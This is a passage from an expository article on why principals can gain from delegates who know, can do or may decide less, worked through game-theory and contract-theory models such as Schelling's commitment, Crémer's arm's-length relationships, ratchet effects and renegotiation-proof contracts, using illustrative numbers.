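# Commitment through less informed or less capable delegates

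## Why would anyone want a representative who knows less or can do less?

People, firms and governments often act through a representative, such as a lawyer, an ambassador, a loan officer or, more recently, an AI system. The party being represented is the *principal*, and the representative is the *delegate*. The usual advice to a principal is to find the most capable delegate available, tell them everything and leave them free to use their judgement. Since the 1950s, writers in economics and game theory (the mathematical study of how people choose when each person's best choice depends on what the others choose) have worked out exceptions to that advice. A principal can sometimes gain by sending a delegate who knows less, can do less or has less authority, because other people will believe a threat or promise that a better equipped delegate would abandon once carrying it out became disadvantageous.

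A *commitment* is an advance step that fixes or narrows what one will later do. A threat or promise is *credible* when others expect the person who made it to carry it out, either because he will want to or because he will have no alternative. A landlord might threaten to leave a flat empty rather than accept less than the asking rent. An applicant who knows how much an empty month costs the landlord has little reason to believe him. The threat becomes credible if the landlord can't be reached until spring and his agent has no power to accept a lower rent.

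### Information for one person, and for two

For someone who decides alone, free information is never harmful. Suppose he picks an action *a* and gets a payoff *u(a, s)* that also depends on a fact *s* he does not know. Without information, he does best by choosing the action with the highest expected payoff, max E[*u(a, s)*]. If he first receives a signal about *s*, he can choose the best action for each signal, and his expected payoff becomes E[max E[*u(a, s)* | signal]]. This is at least as large as before, since he can always ignore the signal and take the action he would have taken without it. Game Theory 101, an online course, makes the same argument and refers readers to the statistician David Blackwell, whose work on comparing experiments is the usual source for the result.

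The argument holds only if the world does not react to what the decision-maker knows. Reading a forecast does not change the chance of rain, but an opponent who knows what the decision-maker is going to learn can plan around it. The freedom to ignore the information is then worth very little, because nobody expects him to ignore it.

A small bargaining game shows this. A woman and a man each claim a whole-number share of 10. If the claims total 10 or less, each gets what they claimed; otherwise, both get nothing. The woman claims first, and the man sees her claim before making his own. If she claims 9, he will claim 1, because claiming more would get him nothing. She can foresee this, so she claims 9 (or even 10, if she trusts him not to block the deal out of spite when he gets nothing either way). He might announce in advance that he will claim 5 whatever she does, but the announcement is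 not credible, because once she has claimed 9, he will prefer 1 to nothing.

Now suppose that he cannot see her claim before he makes his own, and that she knows this. She can no longer make him claim less by claiming more herself. If each expects the other to claim 5, each does best by claiming 5. The even split is now an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither person can gain by changing only their own claim. In that equilibrium he gets 5, whereas with full information he got 1.

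The even split is only one equilibrium among several, though. In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) analysed the general game before testing it in a laboratory. They showed that a responder who sees the first claim gets at most the smallest unit of money. If he does not see it, every pair of claims that exactly uses up the sum is an equilibrium. With 10 to divide in whole numbers, there are eleven such pairs, which still include 9 for her and 1 for him, and 10 for her and 0 for him. There is also a twelfth equilibrium, in which both claim 10 and get nothing. Poulsen and Roos reached the even split by assuming that people would settle on it as the obvious choice. Not seeing the claim therefore frees the responder from an almost certain bad outcome and makes better ones possible, but which outcome he gets depends on what the two people expect of each other. She must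 also know that he is not looking, a condition that raises its own difficulties.

Knowing a plain fact can do the same harm as knowing the other player's move did in that game. Suppose an investor can put money into a venture or stay out. If she invests, her partner either runs it honestly or tries one of two frauds. Exactly one of the frauds would work, and each is equally likely to be that one. If she stays out, she keeps 1 and he gets nothing. Honest management gives each of them 2. A fraud that works gives him 3 and her nothing, and a fraud that fails leaves both with nothing. If he doesn't know which fraud works, he expects 1.5 from trying one, so he prefers honesty, and she invests. If he finds out which one works, he prefers the 3. She foresees that and stays out, so he gets nothing instead of 2. He would gladly promise honesty, but she has no reason to believe him. Game Theory 101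 describes the general mechanism, in which ignorance can make a cooperative strategy credible and private information can remove that credibility.

The investor moves first and only needs to work out what her partner will want afterwards, whereas the two claimants have to coordinate on one of a dozen outcomes. In *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, Awaya and Krishna (2020) found that the same loss can arise in another way in global games, where players act on imperfect signals about underlying economic conditions. Even when such a game has a single equilibrium, the better informed player may get the lower payoff. He knows more about the economy, but he may be less sure of what his rival will do, and that uncertainty can reduce his payoff by more than his extra knowledge raises it.

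### Schelling on binding oneself

The general argument predates these models and owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he later recalled getting the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory ("not the book itself"), then spending five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations watching people use it.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Within the range of prices both sides could accept, each would rather give way than lose the sale, and each knows this about the other, so their preferences alone don't determine the price. Now the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total,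 more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet, she can only take $16,000 or keep the house, so the buyer gains by having made one of his own options worse.

Schelling immediately saw the flaw in this. The seller can find the third party and offer him a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party has every reason to accept, because he will collect nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The strength of a commitment by contract therefore depends on how hard it is to reach or tempt the other party. Economists now call this *renegotiation*, which means replacing an agreement with another that all its parties prefer by then. It is a problem for nearly every scheme of this kind.

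A delegate can serve the same purpose as the bet. In Schelling's version, a board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000, and the directors cannot meet again for several months. However clever and well informed the agent is, he has no power to concede, and a seller who understands this stops asking for more. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, which includes the earlier essay, Schelling (1960) therefore doubted the maxim that one should pick good negotiators and give them full flexibility, a maxim he noted was popular with negotiators. A government whose envoys are bound by a statute that the legislature cannot meet in time to amend holds a firmer position than one whose envoys may settle for whatever they can get.

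Cutting communication is a related tactic. A threat works only if it reaches its target, so someone who cannot receive messages is hard to threaten. A firm that passes its unpaid bills to a collection agency makes itself unavailable to hear debtors' pleas. Schelling also observed that state troops put down the Detroit race riot of 1943 after the local police had failed, and he thought outsiders might succeed in such cases partly because they are bad at picking up a local crowd's threats. Being unreachable helps only *before* the other side has bound itself to the threat; afterwards, the unreachable party just suffers the consequences. If the threatener does not realise that no message is getting through, both sides may end up with the outcome neither wanted. Much the same happens when two bargainers, each unaware of the other's commitment, bind themselves at the same time to incompatible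 prices.

The examples prove less than their number suggests. Schelling conceded that an observer can seldom tell whether people use such a tactic by calculation, instinct or accident, and the troops in Detroit had other advantages over the police besides being strangers. He did establish the logic of the tactic and one limit on it. Genuine ignorance can help a player when the opponent recognises it and takes it into account, but only in games where the two sides have some interest in common. The advantage disappears in a pure contest, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The two claimants on 10 are rivals over the split, but both want to avoid walking away with nothing, and the responder's blindness influences the other claimant through that shared interest.

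### Knowledge, ability and authority

Schelling moved freely between several ways of limiting a delegate, but they need separate names because they fail in different ways. A *restriction* is any deliberate limit on a delegate. It may apply to information (what the delegate learns), capability (what he is able to do) or discretion (what he may decide without asking). The responder who cannot see the first claim is under a restriction of information. A time lock on a bank vault restricts capability, because the clerk cannot open it early even if he is threatened. A Yale rule that Schelling reported restricted discretion by denying instructors the power to change a course grade once it was on record. An instructor might know that the student deserved a better grade and be able to write it down, but the change would not count.

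When the restriction is on information, it also matters who lacks it. In the claims game it is the delegate, but it can also be the principal. For example, an employer might threaten to dismiss anyone who fails, but relent on learning that a good employee was merely unlucky. Employees can anticipate this, which makes the threat much less effective. An employer who arranges not to find out why people fail is less likely to relent. Economists call it an *arm's-length relationship* when a principal deliberately learns little about an agent beyond his results.

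A person may also want to keep his own later self uninformed. Economists call it *time inconsistency* when someone wants now to do a thing later but expects not to want it when the time comes. His later self is then roughly like a delegate with a will of his own, and he may prefer that this later self not receive news that would serve as an excuse. Blackwell's result does not apply here, because it assumes one person whose wishes stay the same between learning and acting. Schelling reported in 1993 that he had recently turned to this sort of self-management, using the ideas about commitment he had developed for bargaining.

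Gossner (2010), in *Ability and knowledge*, proved that ignorance and incapacity are the same in one precise sense. In game theory, a *strategy* is a complete plan that specifies what a player will do given anything he might know when his turn comes. The partner in the venture has three possible actions: honesty, the first fraud and the second. If he does not know which fraud works, he has three strategies. If he will know, he can choose a separate action for each of the two possibilities, which gives him nine. The nine include the original three, as the plans that prescribe the same action in both cases. More information therefore gives a player a larger set of strategies, and in that sense makes him more able.

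Gossner showed the converse. Consider any two games, each written as a table of strategies and payoffs, where some players have more strategies in the second than in the first. One can always construct two games of incomplete information that have exactly those tables, and in which the same players are better informed in the second. Any difference in ability can therefore be redescribed as a difference in knowledge, so models of not knowing and models of not being able belong in one discussion. Ignorance and inability both shorten the list of plans an opponent has to consider. When a shorter list helps, it helps in both cases because it leaves out a plan that would have tempted the delegate away from his threat or promise.

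The equivalence holds for games written as tables. Schelling had warned half a century earlier that writing a game this way removes the order of the moves and the means of communication and enforcement, which commitments depend on. Two restrictions that are identical in Gossner's sense may therefore hold up differently in practice. The other side might tell a delegate a fact he doesn't know in the middle of the negotiation, but a delegate who lacks an ability usually can't acquire it in that time.

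A similar tactic, easily confused with this one, is to hire a delegate who wants something else. In Schelling's numerical example, a player who has the last move gets a payoff of only 1, because his opponent can predict his response and take advantage of it. The player then irrevocably hands the last move to a third person, whom he pays on a schedule that makes a different response attractive. The opponent foresees that response and chooses differently, which raises the player's payoff to 5. After paying the third person 2, the player keeps 3. The third person sees the whole game and can do anything the player could have done, but the payment schedule gives him different incentives.

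Choosing a delegate with different incentives and choosing one who knows less or can do less are separate devices, though they often occur together. In Schelling's everyday example, a motor insurer can threaten to go to court over a small claim more convincingly than the driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in future claims. This advantage comes from the insurer's incentives, so better information and better lawyers would preserve or increase it. A restricted delegate may share all his principal's aims, but more knowledge or more freedom to act would spoil his usefulness.

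## How can not knowing why an agent failed make a threat believable?

*Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) is the standard model of a principal who knows too much to carry out a threat of dismissal. It shows that cheaper information about an agent's performance can make it harder for the principal to commit to threats. The agent then has less reason to work, and the principal may end up worse off.

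In *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation*, Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) summarise the model. The agent chooses twice how hard to work. After the first choice, the principal may be able to learn the agent's ability. If she does not, her threat to punish a poor first result is more credible, so the agent works harder at the start.

An agent's result depends on both his ability and his effort. A principal who sees only a poor result lowers her estimate of his ability and wants to replace him, so she will carry out her threat to dismiss him without being forced to. If she knows his ability directly, the result doesn't change her estimate of it, and his effort is already in the past. Her decision to keep him then depends only on his ability, and he can't change it by working.

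### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Crémer. A principal hires an agent for two years. Half of all agents are good, and each agent knows whether he is good. In the first year, a good agent succeeds with probability 0.8 if he works and fails if he doesn't. A bad agent fails whether or not he works. A success is worth 100 to the principal, who cannot see effort. At the end of the year she either keeps the agent or replaces him with a new one, who has an even chance of being good. For simplicity, the example leaves out Crémer's second choice of effort and assumes that in the second year a good agent is worth 100 to her and a bad one nothing. Keeping the job is worth 50 to the agent, and working in the first year costs him 20.

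Suppose first that she can't find out who is good, and that she expects good agents to work. Out of 100 agents, 40 succeed. The 60 who fail are the 50 bad ones and 10 unlucky good ones, so a failed agent has a 1/6 chance of being good. A replacement has a 1/2 chance, so she prefers the replacement. Working therefore raises a good agent's chance of keeping the job from 0 to 0.8. That is worth 40 to him and working costs him 20, so he works.

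Now suppose she learns each agent's ability before deciding. A good agent who has failed is still worth 100 to her next year, while a replacement is worth an expected 50, so she keeps him. He can foresee this, so he makes no effort, and every agent fails in the first year.

But a principal who doesn't know why an agent failed is also more likely to have a bad agent in the second year. Out of 100 agents, she keeps the 40 who succeeded, all of them good, and replaces the other 60, which gives her 30 more good ones. Her second-year agent is therefore good with probability 0.70. An informed principal keeps all 50 good agents and gets 25 more by replacing the bad ones, for a probability of 0.75. The difference arises because the uninformed principal dismisses 10 good agents who were unlucky, and half of their replacements are bad.

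Over the two years, the uninformed principal expects 40 + 70 = 110, and the informed one expects 75. The informed principal would do better only if a good agent in the second year were worth more than eight times as much as a first-year success.

The threat also depends on the principal expecting good agents to work. If she expects nobody to work, she expects everyone to fail, so failure is no evidence of low ability. If replacing an agent costs her anything, she then keeps them all. This is also an equilibrium, because good agents have no reason to work if they will be kept anyway. Even in the better equilibrium, she will carry out the threat only if a replacement costs her less than about 33, which is what she gains by exchanging a 1/6 chance of a good agent for a 1/2 chance.

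### What happens when finding out gets cheaper

Crémer's result concerns the cost of information, and the example shows why that cost matters. Suppose an audit would reveal a failed agent's ability. When good agents are working, there is a 1/6 chance that a failed agent is good, and learning this saves the principal 50. The audit is therefore worth about 8.3 to her.

If an audit costs 9, she doesn't audit, her threat remains believable, and she expects 110. If it costs 8, she will audit every failure. Good agents foresee that and stop working, so everyone fails and she has to audit them all. She then expects 75 − 8 = 67, which is 43 less than when an audit costs 9.

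The same calculation shows that a promise not to investigate is not very believable by itself. Once an agent has failed, the principal wants to investigate whenever the cost is low enough, so something has to keep the cost high. A good agent who has failed can also undermine the promise, because he would gain 50 by proving his ability. If he can bring her proof, her decision not to investigate achieves nothing. His word alone does no harm, because bad agents would say the same thing.

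### Could a contract or a reputation do the same work?

A contract requiring the principal to dismiss anyone who fails is an alternative to keeping her uninformed, but it is vulnerable to renegotiation, the problem Crémer built his model around. When the principal knows that the failed agent is good, she gains 50 by ignoring the clause and so does he, and nobody else has a reason to enforce it. Schelling's house buyer had the same problem with his bet. An uninformed principal hears the same plea from every failed agent and refuses it because five out of six of them are bad.

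If the principal could bind herself by contract, she would have no use for ignorance. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that parties who can commit themselves not to renegotiate never lose by being able to observe more, because a better informed contract can always do at least as well. In the example, it can do strictly better. Suppose the principal knows everyone's ability and binds herself to dismiss half of the good agents who fail, chosen by lot, along with all the bad ones. Working then raises a good agent's chance of keeping the job from 0.5 to 0.9, which is just enough to make the effort worthwhile. Her second-year agent is good with probability 0.725, compared with 0.70 under ignorance, and the first-year results are the same. Ignorance is therefore a rather wasteful substitute for the power to commit, because it works by dismissing good agents who could have stayed.

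Reputation is a stronger alternative to ignorance as a way to make the threat believable. An informed principal gains 50 once by sparing a good agent who failed. If later agents see this and stop working, each later hire brings her 75 instead of 110, a loss of 35. Two such losses outweigh the gain, unless she cares little about the future. A large employer who is always hiring may therefore be able to carry out the threat even when she knows why an agent failed, as long as her staff can see whom she spares. Ignorance is more useful to a principal who hires rarely, or whose later agents can't see how she treated earlier ones.

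### Harder targets after good results

Knowledge can make a principal too lenient after a failure, as in the example, or too demanding after a success. Economists call the second problem the *ratchet effect*. Good results bring harder targets, so people hold back their results.

Laffont and Tirole's *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1988) gave the classic two-period account. The agent knows his own ability better than the principal does. She sees his first-period cost or profit, which depends on his ability and on effort she can't see, and then revises his terms for the second period. He can accept them or quit. Because she can't commit in advance to leaving the terms unchanged, an able agent who performs well risks worse terms later. The paper found that this leads to a good deal of *pooling*, in which agents of different ability perform the same in the first period and the principal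 learns little about their ability.

The effect can also raise the amount a buyer must pay for honesty. In another invented case, a supplier fills one order a year at a cost of either 60 or 80, and only he knows which. The buyer badly needs the order, so if she doesn't know the cost she pays 80. A supplier with a cost of 60 therefore earns 20 next year if he keeps quiet and nothing if he has admitted his cost. Leaving interest aside, she must offer him at least 20 this year to tell the truth. But if whoever sets next year's price will never see this year's answer, the supplier doesn't risk next year's 20 by telling the truth, so a smaller reward is enough.

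Crémer (2010), in *Arm's-Length Relationships without Moral Hazard*, showed more generally that cutting the flow of information between principal and agent can strengthen the agent's incentive to reveal what he privately knows. This holds even without moral hazard, the economists' term for the problem of effort that the principal cannot see. The article is about getting people to tell the truth, rather than getting them to work as in the earlier article. In the supplier example, the buyer goes on paying 80 next year for an order that costs 60 to fill. She gains only if knowing the true cost this year, perhaps to decide how much to order, is worth more to her than the overpayment.

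The ratchet effect can operate even when the agent starts with no private information. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar, 2014) models a firm and a worker who both start out not knowing how difficult the job is and learn from the results. If the worker secretly slacks, output falls and the firm concludes that the job is hard. Bhaskar found that the incentive problem is more serious in this case than when the worker starts with private information. Unless the worker gets some share of the surplus, incentive contracts can break down altogether. He also mentions Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment with a well-known reputation for not cutting piece rates just because its workers earn a lot. This reputation makes the company's promise believable, just as an employer can make its threats believable by continuing to dismiss people, and the company did not have to know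 less about its workers to achieve this.

### Buying the supplier

These ideas bear on an old puzzle about the size of firms. Suppose a manufacturer buys one of its suppliers, which is called *vertical integration*. The manufacturer could let the new division run as if it were still independent and intervene only where that helps. By that reasoning, the purchase could never make anything worse, and there would be no limit to how much one firm should own.

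In *Vertical Integration*, a translation of his 1995 article for managers, Crémer (2025) replies that nobody would believe the instruction. When an outside subcontractor delivers late and raises its prices too fast, many firms will replace it, even at considerable cost. When a firm's own division does the same, the firm looks carefully into the reasons and tries to help. Crémer calls this the "second chance phenomenon" and attributes it to the difficulty of investigating an outsider. To audit one seriously, the firm has to learn an unfamiliar management control system, while the outsider does its best to look good. The head of a division knows that he will suffer less for failing than an outsider would. He may work less hard, though Crémer thinks it more realistic that he gives in more easily to his staff's demands or to the appeal of technical experiments.

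In the example, selling the division raises the price of the audit from 8 to 9. This helps only if the client can drop the supplier afterwards without hurting itself too much. In a case from Crémer's article, an oil well can't credibly threaten to cut off the refinery at the other end of its pipeline, because the two are so closely tied that doing so would hurt the well too much. In that case, the difficulty of carrying out threats is an argument for common ownership.

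Michael Riordan, another economist of the firm, reached a similar conclusion by studying investment. Dewatripont and Maskin describe his 1987 model of defence procurement, in which a government can observe a signal about a firm's production costs before offering it a contract. The government may prefer not to observe it, because the firm will invest less beforehand if it expects the contract to depend on what the government learns. Riordan (2007), in *Vertical Integration*, applies the same idea to ownership. Integration gives the owner better information, which reduces the cost of bargaining, but it also makes managers who are now employees less willing to invest, because the owner is better placed to take the returns. Both Crémer and Riordan conclude that managers make less effort when they expect the owner to be well informed, Crémer because the owner would forgive too much and Riordan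 because the owner would take too much.

Neither argument fully explains why a change of ownership should change who knows what, and Riordan lists this as an open question. Crémer, following a 1990 essay by Riordan, points out that after a purchase the parent company controls the accounts and divides up shared expenses, which makes the division's own profit harder to measure. The parent may understand its manager better but have a worse measure of performance on which to base his rewards. Comparing integrated and independent suppliers would therefore mix the effect of losing the threat with the effect of worse accounts.

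The evidence for all this was thin when Crémer wrote. He said that the theory of organisations was extremely difficult to test statistically, and that the support he found most convincing came from talking to people in business. Such conversations can show that managers recognise the problem, but not how much weaker a division's incentives are or how much of that weakness comes from what head office knows.

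### When better information makes people work harder

Whether principals should know less depends largely on what they would learn, as work on *career concerns* shows. A person with career concerns works hard now so that employers will think well of him and pay him more later, even if no contract rewards his effort directly.

Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, start from a model by the economist Bengt Holmström. A manager's performance is *y* = *θ* + *a* + *ε*, where *θ* is talent, *a* is effort and *ε* is luck. Nobody knows her talent at the start, and only she sees her effort. Next year's wage will equal the talent that employers then expect her to have. If talent and luck follow normal distributions with variances σ²<sub>θ</sub> and σ²<sub>ε</sub>, she raises her effort until the cost of a little more equals

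δ · σ²<sub>θ</sub> / (σ²<sub>θ</sub> + σ²<sub>ε</sub>),

where δ is the weight she puts on next year. The fraction is the share of any unexpectedly good performance that employers put down to talent.

If both variances are 1, the fraction is 1/2. If employers get a separate report that reduces the variance of her talent to 1/3, the fraction falls to 1/4 and she works less. If the report is instead about luck and reduces the variance of *ε* to 1/3, the fraction rises to 3/4 and she works more. When employers know her talent exactly, the fraction is zero. Likewise, the informed principal in the dismissal example has nothing left to learn from results, so the agent has no reason to produce good ones.

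Under a general rule from Dewatripont and colleagues, an extra signal strengthens incentives if, for the performance employers already see, more effort would move the signal in the direction they read as a sign of talent, and weakens incentives if more effort would move it the other way. A test of talent weakens incentives because, for a given performance, more effort means that less of the performance came from talent, so the test score is likely to be lower.

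The dismissal example fits this pattern. Suppose that good agents who work fail only when a flood closes the site, which happens one year in five and stops everybody. The principal can't learn who is good, but she can learn whether there was a flood. Failure in a flood year is no evidence about ability, so she keeps the agent if replacing him costs her anything. In a dry year she dismisses anyone who fails. Working now raises a good agent's chance of keeping the job from 0.2 to 1, the same gain of 0.8 as before, so he still works. Her second-year agent is still good with probability 0.70, but no good agent loses his job through bad luck. An employer can therefore accept a flood as an excuse without weakening her threat, but excusing an agent who failed because he is good at the job would weaken it.

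Coarser information can also help by hiding differences between results. Dewatripont and colleagues give the example of a student whose talent is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 5, and whose grade is her talent, plus 1 if she works. She does not know her talent, and she will work only if it raises her expected future reward by enough to justify the effort, an amount between 1/3 and 2/3. If the university publishes exact grades, working raises her expected reward by at most 1/3, since it improves her standing only if her talent is 0. If it reports only pass or fail, with the pass mark at 1, working guarantees a pass and groups her with the brilliant students. Her expected reward is then 2 instead of 4/3, so she works. The result depends on the unusual distribution of talents. When talent and luck both follow more regular distributions, such as the normal, exact grades produce more effort than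 pass or fail.

Watching what people do can cause different problems from watching how things turn out. Prat (2005) studied experts who want to seem able and who have useful private information about the right decision. If the principal sees the decision as well as its consequences, the expert is tempted to ignore what he knows and do what people expect of an able expert. For instance, a fund manager whose client reviews every trade may buy what good managers are supposed to buy, even when he has reason to think it a mistake.

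## Why would parties to a contract choose to observe less?

Crémer's principal stays ignorant so that she can threaten someone else. Two parties to a contract may also agree that one of them should observe less than she could, because they expect to renegotiate later and both would be better off today if they could not.

Courts usually let the parties to a contract replace it whenever both agree. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, explain why this freedom can hurt the parties, even though neither has to accept a change. If a contract can cover every eventuality, renegotiation has no benefit, because the parties could have written any useful change into the original, but it can still do harm, because people's early behaviour depends on what they expect to happen under the contract later. For example, a teacher announces a test for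 Tuesday to make her pupils study on Monday. Once they have studied, everyone would rather cancel the test, but pupils who expect it to be cancelled won't study.

The parties could promise an outsider a large sum if they ever renegotiate, but they could then buy him off, as in Schelling's house sale. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that a market might develop for outsiders with a reputation for being incorruptible. The parties could also arrange for one of them not to receive the information that would prompt a renegotiation.

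### Insuring a manager

In Dewatripont and Maskin's *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation*, an owner hires a manager for a task. The manager can save himself effort by investing in capital and then hiring labour. After signing the contract, he alone learns how easily he can delegate the work. He pays for capital and labour out of a budget and keeps whatever is left. He is *risk-averse*, meaning he would accept a somewhat lower average income in exchange for a steadier one, while the owner cares only about averages. She should therefore insure him by giving him a larger budget when delegation is hard. But she can't see whether it is hard, and a manager who finds it easy would like the larger budget too.

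In this invented example, a machine costs 12, staff cost 2, and delegation is equally likely to be hard or easy. The table shows the value of the effort he saves minus what he spends.

| What he uses | Delegation is hard | Delegation is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Staff | 3 − 2 = 1 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Machine | 3 − 12 = −9 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Machine and staff | 9 − 14 = −5 | 30 − 14 = 16 |

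Without insurance, the manager gets 1 when delegation is hard and 16 when it is easy. If the owner could see which case had arisen, she could add 7.5 to his budget in the hard case and deduct 7.5 in the easy one, so that he always got 8.5. Since she can't, a manager who found delegation easy would claim it was hard, rely on staff alone and collect 8 + 7.5 = 15.5.

Now suppose she can see only whether he hires staff. She adds 8 to his budget if he hires nobody and deducts 8 if he hires staff. When delegation is hard, he hires nobody and gets 8. When it is easy, he buys the machine, hires staff and gets 16 − 8 = 8. He gains nothing by pretending that delegation is hard when it is easy, because the most he can get without staff is also 8. The contract wastes the saving of 1 that staff would have brought in the hard case, but he now gets 8 for certain. The contract works because going without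 staff costs him little when delegation is hard and a lot when it is easy.

The insurance fails if she can also see whether he buys the machine, because he has to decide that before he hires anyone. If he doesn't buy one, she concludes that delegation is hard. Staff would then save 3 and cost only 2, so she and the manager can share a gain of 1 by changing the contract. She offers to add 7.5 to his budget even if he hires staff, which gives him 8.5 instead of 8 and saves her 0.5. But a manager with an easy task can foresee this offer, so he skips the machine, waits for her to propose the change and ends up with 15.5.

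Dewatripont and Maskin consider two kinds of contract that would survive renegotiation. In a *separating* contract, the manager chooses different amounts of capital in the two cases. His choice reveals which case he is in, so the contract must let him hire the efficient amount of labour from the start. In the example, the owner can then add no more than 4 when he has no machine and deduct 4 when he has one, since a bigger difference would make it worthwhile to pretend to be in the other case. He gets 5 in the hard case and 12 in the easy one. In a *pooling* contract, he chooses the same capital in both cases, so the owner learns nothing from his choice. If he never buys the machine, she can add 4 when he hires nobody and deduct 4 when he hires staff, which gives him 4 either way. She won't offer to change this contract, because a manager with an easy task would accept the offer too. But he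 has to do without the machine even when it would be most useful.

If the manager would rather have 8 for certain than an even chance of 5 or 12, it is best for the owner not to see the machine. He could also act unpredictably, sometimes skipping the machine when delegation is easy, so that she learns only part of the truth. Acting unpredictably can't improve on the contract about staff, because that contract already gives the parties as much as they could get by binding themselves.

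If the parties could commit not to renegotiate, her seeing the machine would do no harm, since they could leave it out of the contract. If they can renegotiate, she has to be unable to see it, because she bases her offer on what she knows, whether or not the contract covers it.

### Can the owner really avoid finding out?

In Crémer's model, the principal stays ignorant only while audits are expensive. In Dewatripont and Maskin's, the obstacle is that some kinds of monitoring have to start early. If the investment is intangible and the owner doesn't send anyone to observe it at the outset, she may be unable to work out afterwards how much the manager invested. The parties may therefore choose not to set up monitoring even when it would be free.

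Dewatripont and Maskin acknowledge a weakness in this arrangement. The owner may be able to renegotiate if she knows that the manager has finished investing, even if she doesn't know how much he invested. By then, a manager with an easy task has invested in capital that is of little use without labour, so he has more to lose by pretending it is hard. She can then offer a slightly larger staff in exchange for a smaller budget. To rule this out, Dewatripont and Maskin assume that she can't tell when he has invested. For example, the technology might require the investment at an unpredictable date known only to him, with hiring soon after.

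The arrangement would also fail if the manager could prove that he has no machine, just as proof of ability would undo the arrangement in the dismissal example. He could show the owner an empty workshop and invite the offer that they had hoped to prevent.

### Watching the cheaper input

What the owner observes also matters. In the example, if she sees only the staff, she can guarantee the manager 8. If she sees only the machine, she can do no better than 5 in the hard case and 12 in the easy one, because he can hire staff unobserved while pretending that delegation is hard.

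This is an instance of what Dewatripont and Maskin call the *cheap factor principle*. Suppose an owner can monitor only one of two inputs, which are equally productive but differ in price. If the easy case is different enough from the hard one, the parties do better when she monitors the cheaper input. A manager who is pretending won't use much of the expensive input anyway, but if the cheap one is unmonitored, he can use it freely to make up for whatever he has to go without.

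Monitoring the cheap input also has a drawback. When delegation is hard, the manager uses too little of whichever input the principal monitors, and going without a cheap, useful input wastes more than going without an expensive one. If the hard and easy cases are very different, the benefit of preventing pretence outweighs this waste. If they are nearly alike, it may not, and the principal may do better to monitor the expensive input. The proof also requires the manager to be so risk-averse that extra money means almost nothing to him once he is much richer.

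The order of the decisions matters just as much. An owner who already sees capital never loses by seeing labour too, because labour is chosen last and leaves nothing to renegotiate. Seeing labour alone can be strictly better than seeing both, but Dewatripont and Maskin prove this only when capital is expensive, labour is cheap and the two cases are far apart. If staff cost 4 in the example, they would no longer be worth hiring when delegation was hard, so the owner would have no change to propose and seeing the machine would be harmless. If capital is the cheaper input and the cases are far enough apart, a contract that uses both inputs is better than one that uses either alone.

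Economists had usually explained simple contracts by the cost of writing and enforcing complicated ones, or by the limits of human foresight. Dewatripont and Maskin showed that parties with none of these difficulties might still choose a simple contract. They conjectured that contracts should become simpler the longer they last, since a long contract gives the parties more occasions to renegotiate. But the simplicity of real contracts is weak evidence for their theory, because a contract that leaves out capital to prevent renegotiation looks the same as one that leaves it out because capital is hard to measure.

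### Leaving the decision with the person who knows

Information can't prompt a renegotiation if it arrives when there is nothing left to change. In their survey, Dewatripont and Maskin describe a firm that buys insurance and chooses its level of employment in each of two periods. Its first choice reveals how profitable it is, and the insurer then proposes a change for the second period. If the firm can't adjust employment after the first period, the insurer learns just as much but has nothing to propose. This rigidity works as well as a binding promise when conditions are the same in both periods, but it can leave the parties worse off if conditions differ or important news arrives later.

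The same reasoning applies to who should decide. Poitevin (1995), in *Contract Renegotiation and Organizational Design*, considers a production manager who learns how good a new technology is. In a centralised firm, he reports this to head office, which tells him how much to produce and pays him according to an agreed schedule. To keep his reports honest, the schedule usually has to be deliberately inefficient, for example by setting output too low when the technology is poor. Once he has reported, both sides want to remove the inefficiency, so they renegotiate. Expecting this, he has less reason to report honestly.

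In a decentralised firm, a schedule ties the manager's pay to output, and he decides how much to produce. Head office can infer what he knew only after production is over. By then only his pay is left to renegotiate, and any change to it would make one side worse off. Poitevin proved that when only the manager has private information, this arrangement does as well as a contract that the parties could never renegotiate. The manager in *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation* also makes his own decisions, but his investment reveals what he knows before the hiring takes place.

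Leaving everything to the manager is less attractive when head office also has information, such as the state of demand, because a manager who decides without it may produce the wrong amount. Poitevin found that complete decentralisation is then never better than a suitable hierarchy, in which one side reports what it knows and the other decides. If one side's information matters much less, that side should do the reporting, since this limits the damage from renegotiation. Having both sides report to the centre makes sense only when both kinds of information are important.

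### A lender who can't afford a second loan

The owner's ignorance protects the manager's contract, which both of them want to keep when they sign it. Ignorance can also strengthen one party's threat against other people, as it did for Crémer's principal, and those people may be worse off as a result. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) studies a threat of this kind that lenders make to entrepreneurs with bad projects.

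Suppose ten entrepreneurs apply for loans. Eight have good projects, which cost 1 and return 1.3 after a year. The other two have bad projects, which cost 1 now and another 1 next year. These return 1.5 if the lender pays both times and nothing if it pays only once. The lender can't tell the projects apart at the start. After a year, it has spent 1 on each bad project and can get 1.5 by spending another 1. It therefore pays again, since it then loses 0.5 on each bad project instead of 1. Entrepreneurs with bad projects expect this and apply. The lender makes 8 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.4. If it could convince them that it would refuse a second loan, they wouldn't apply and it would make 2.4.

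A clause in the loan contract isn't convincing, because lender and borrower would agree after a year to ignore it. A lender that has no money left, however, has to bring in an outside lender, who knows less about the project.

Suppose a finished bad project sells for either 8 or nothing. The chance of a sale is 50% if the original lender supervises the project closely, which costs 2.5, and 10% otherwise. The project is therefore worth 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 with supervision and 0.8 without. A lender with enough money for both loans supervises, because this raises the expected sale price by 3.2, which is more than the 2.5 it costs.

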